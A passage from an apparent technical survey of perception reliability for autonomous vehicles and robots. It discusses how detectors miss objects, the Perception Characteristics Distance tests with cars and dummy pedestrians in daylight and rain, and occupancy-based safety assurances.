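Missed objects are a more basic difficulty, because if a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to give a low score. Segmentation avoids this problem by labelling every pixel, but neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. If a thousand pixels each have a competence of 0.99, the result could be ten scattered errors, which hardly matter, or a 1% chance that all thousand are wrong and a whole pedestrian is missing.

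One way to account for missed objects is to measure in advance where a detector stops being reliable. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) estimates how far away an object can be while a model still detects it with a chosen quality and probability, much as $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ set the required accuracy and probability in Rajendran and LeVine's definition. The tests covered object detection and the outlining of individual objects, with a car and a dummy pedestrian as targets, in clear daylight, in rain by day, and in rain at night with and without streetlights. A car could use this distance to choose a speed at which it can always stop within the range where its detector works. But the distance describes a model under given conditions, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular detection is correct.

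*Perceive with confidence* (2025) also goes beyond single labels. It aims to provide statistical safety assurances for robots that use large pretrained models to detect which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Occupancy is more relevant to navigation than the correctness of a label, because a robot can avoid an occupied space without identifying the object in it.
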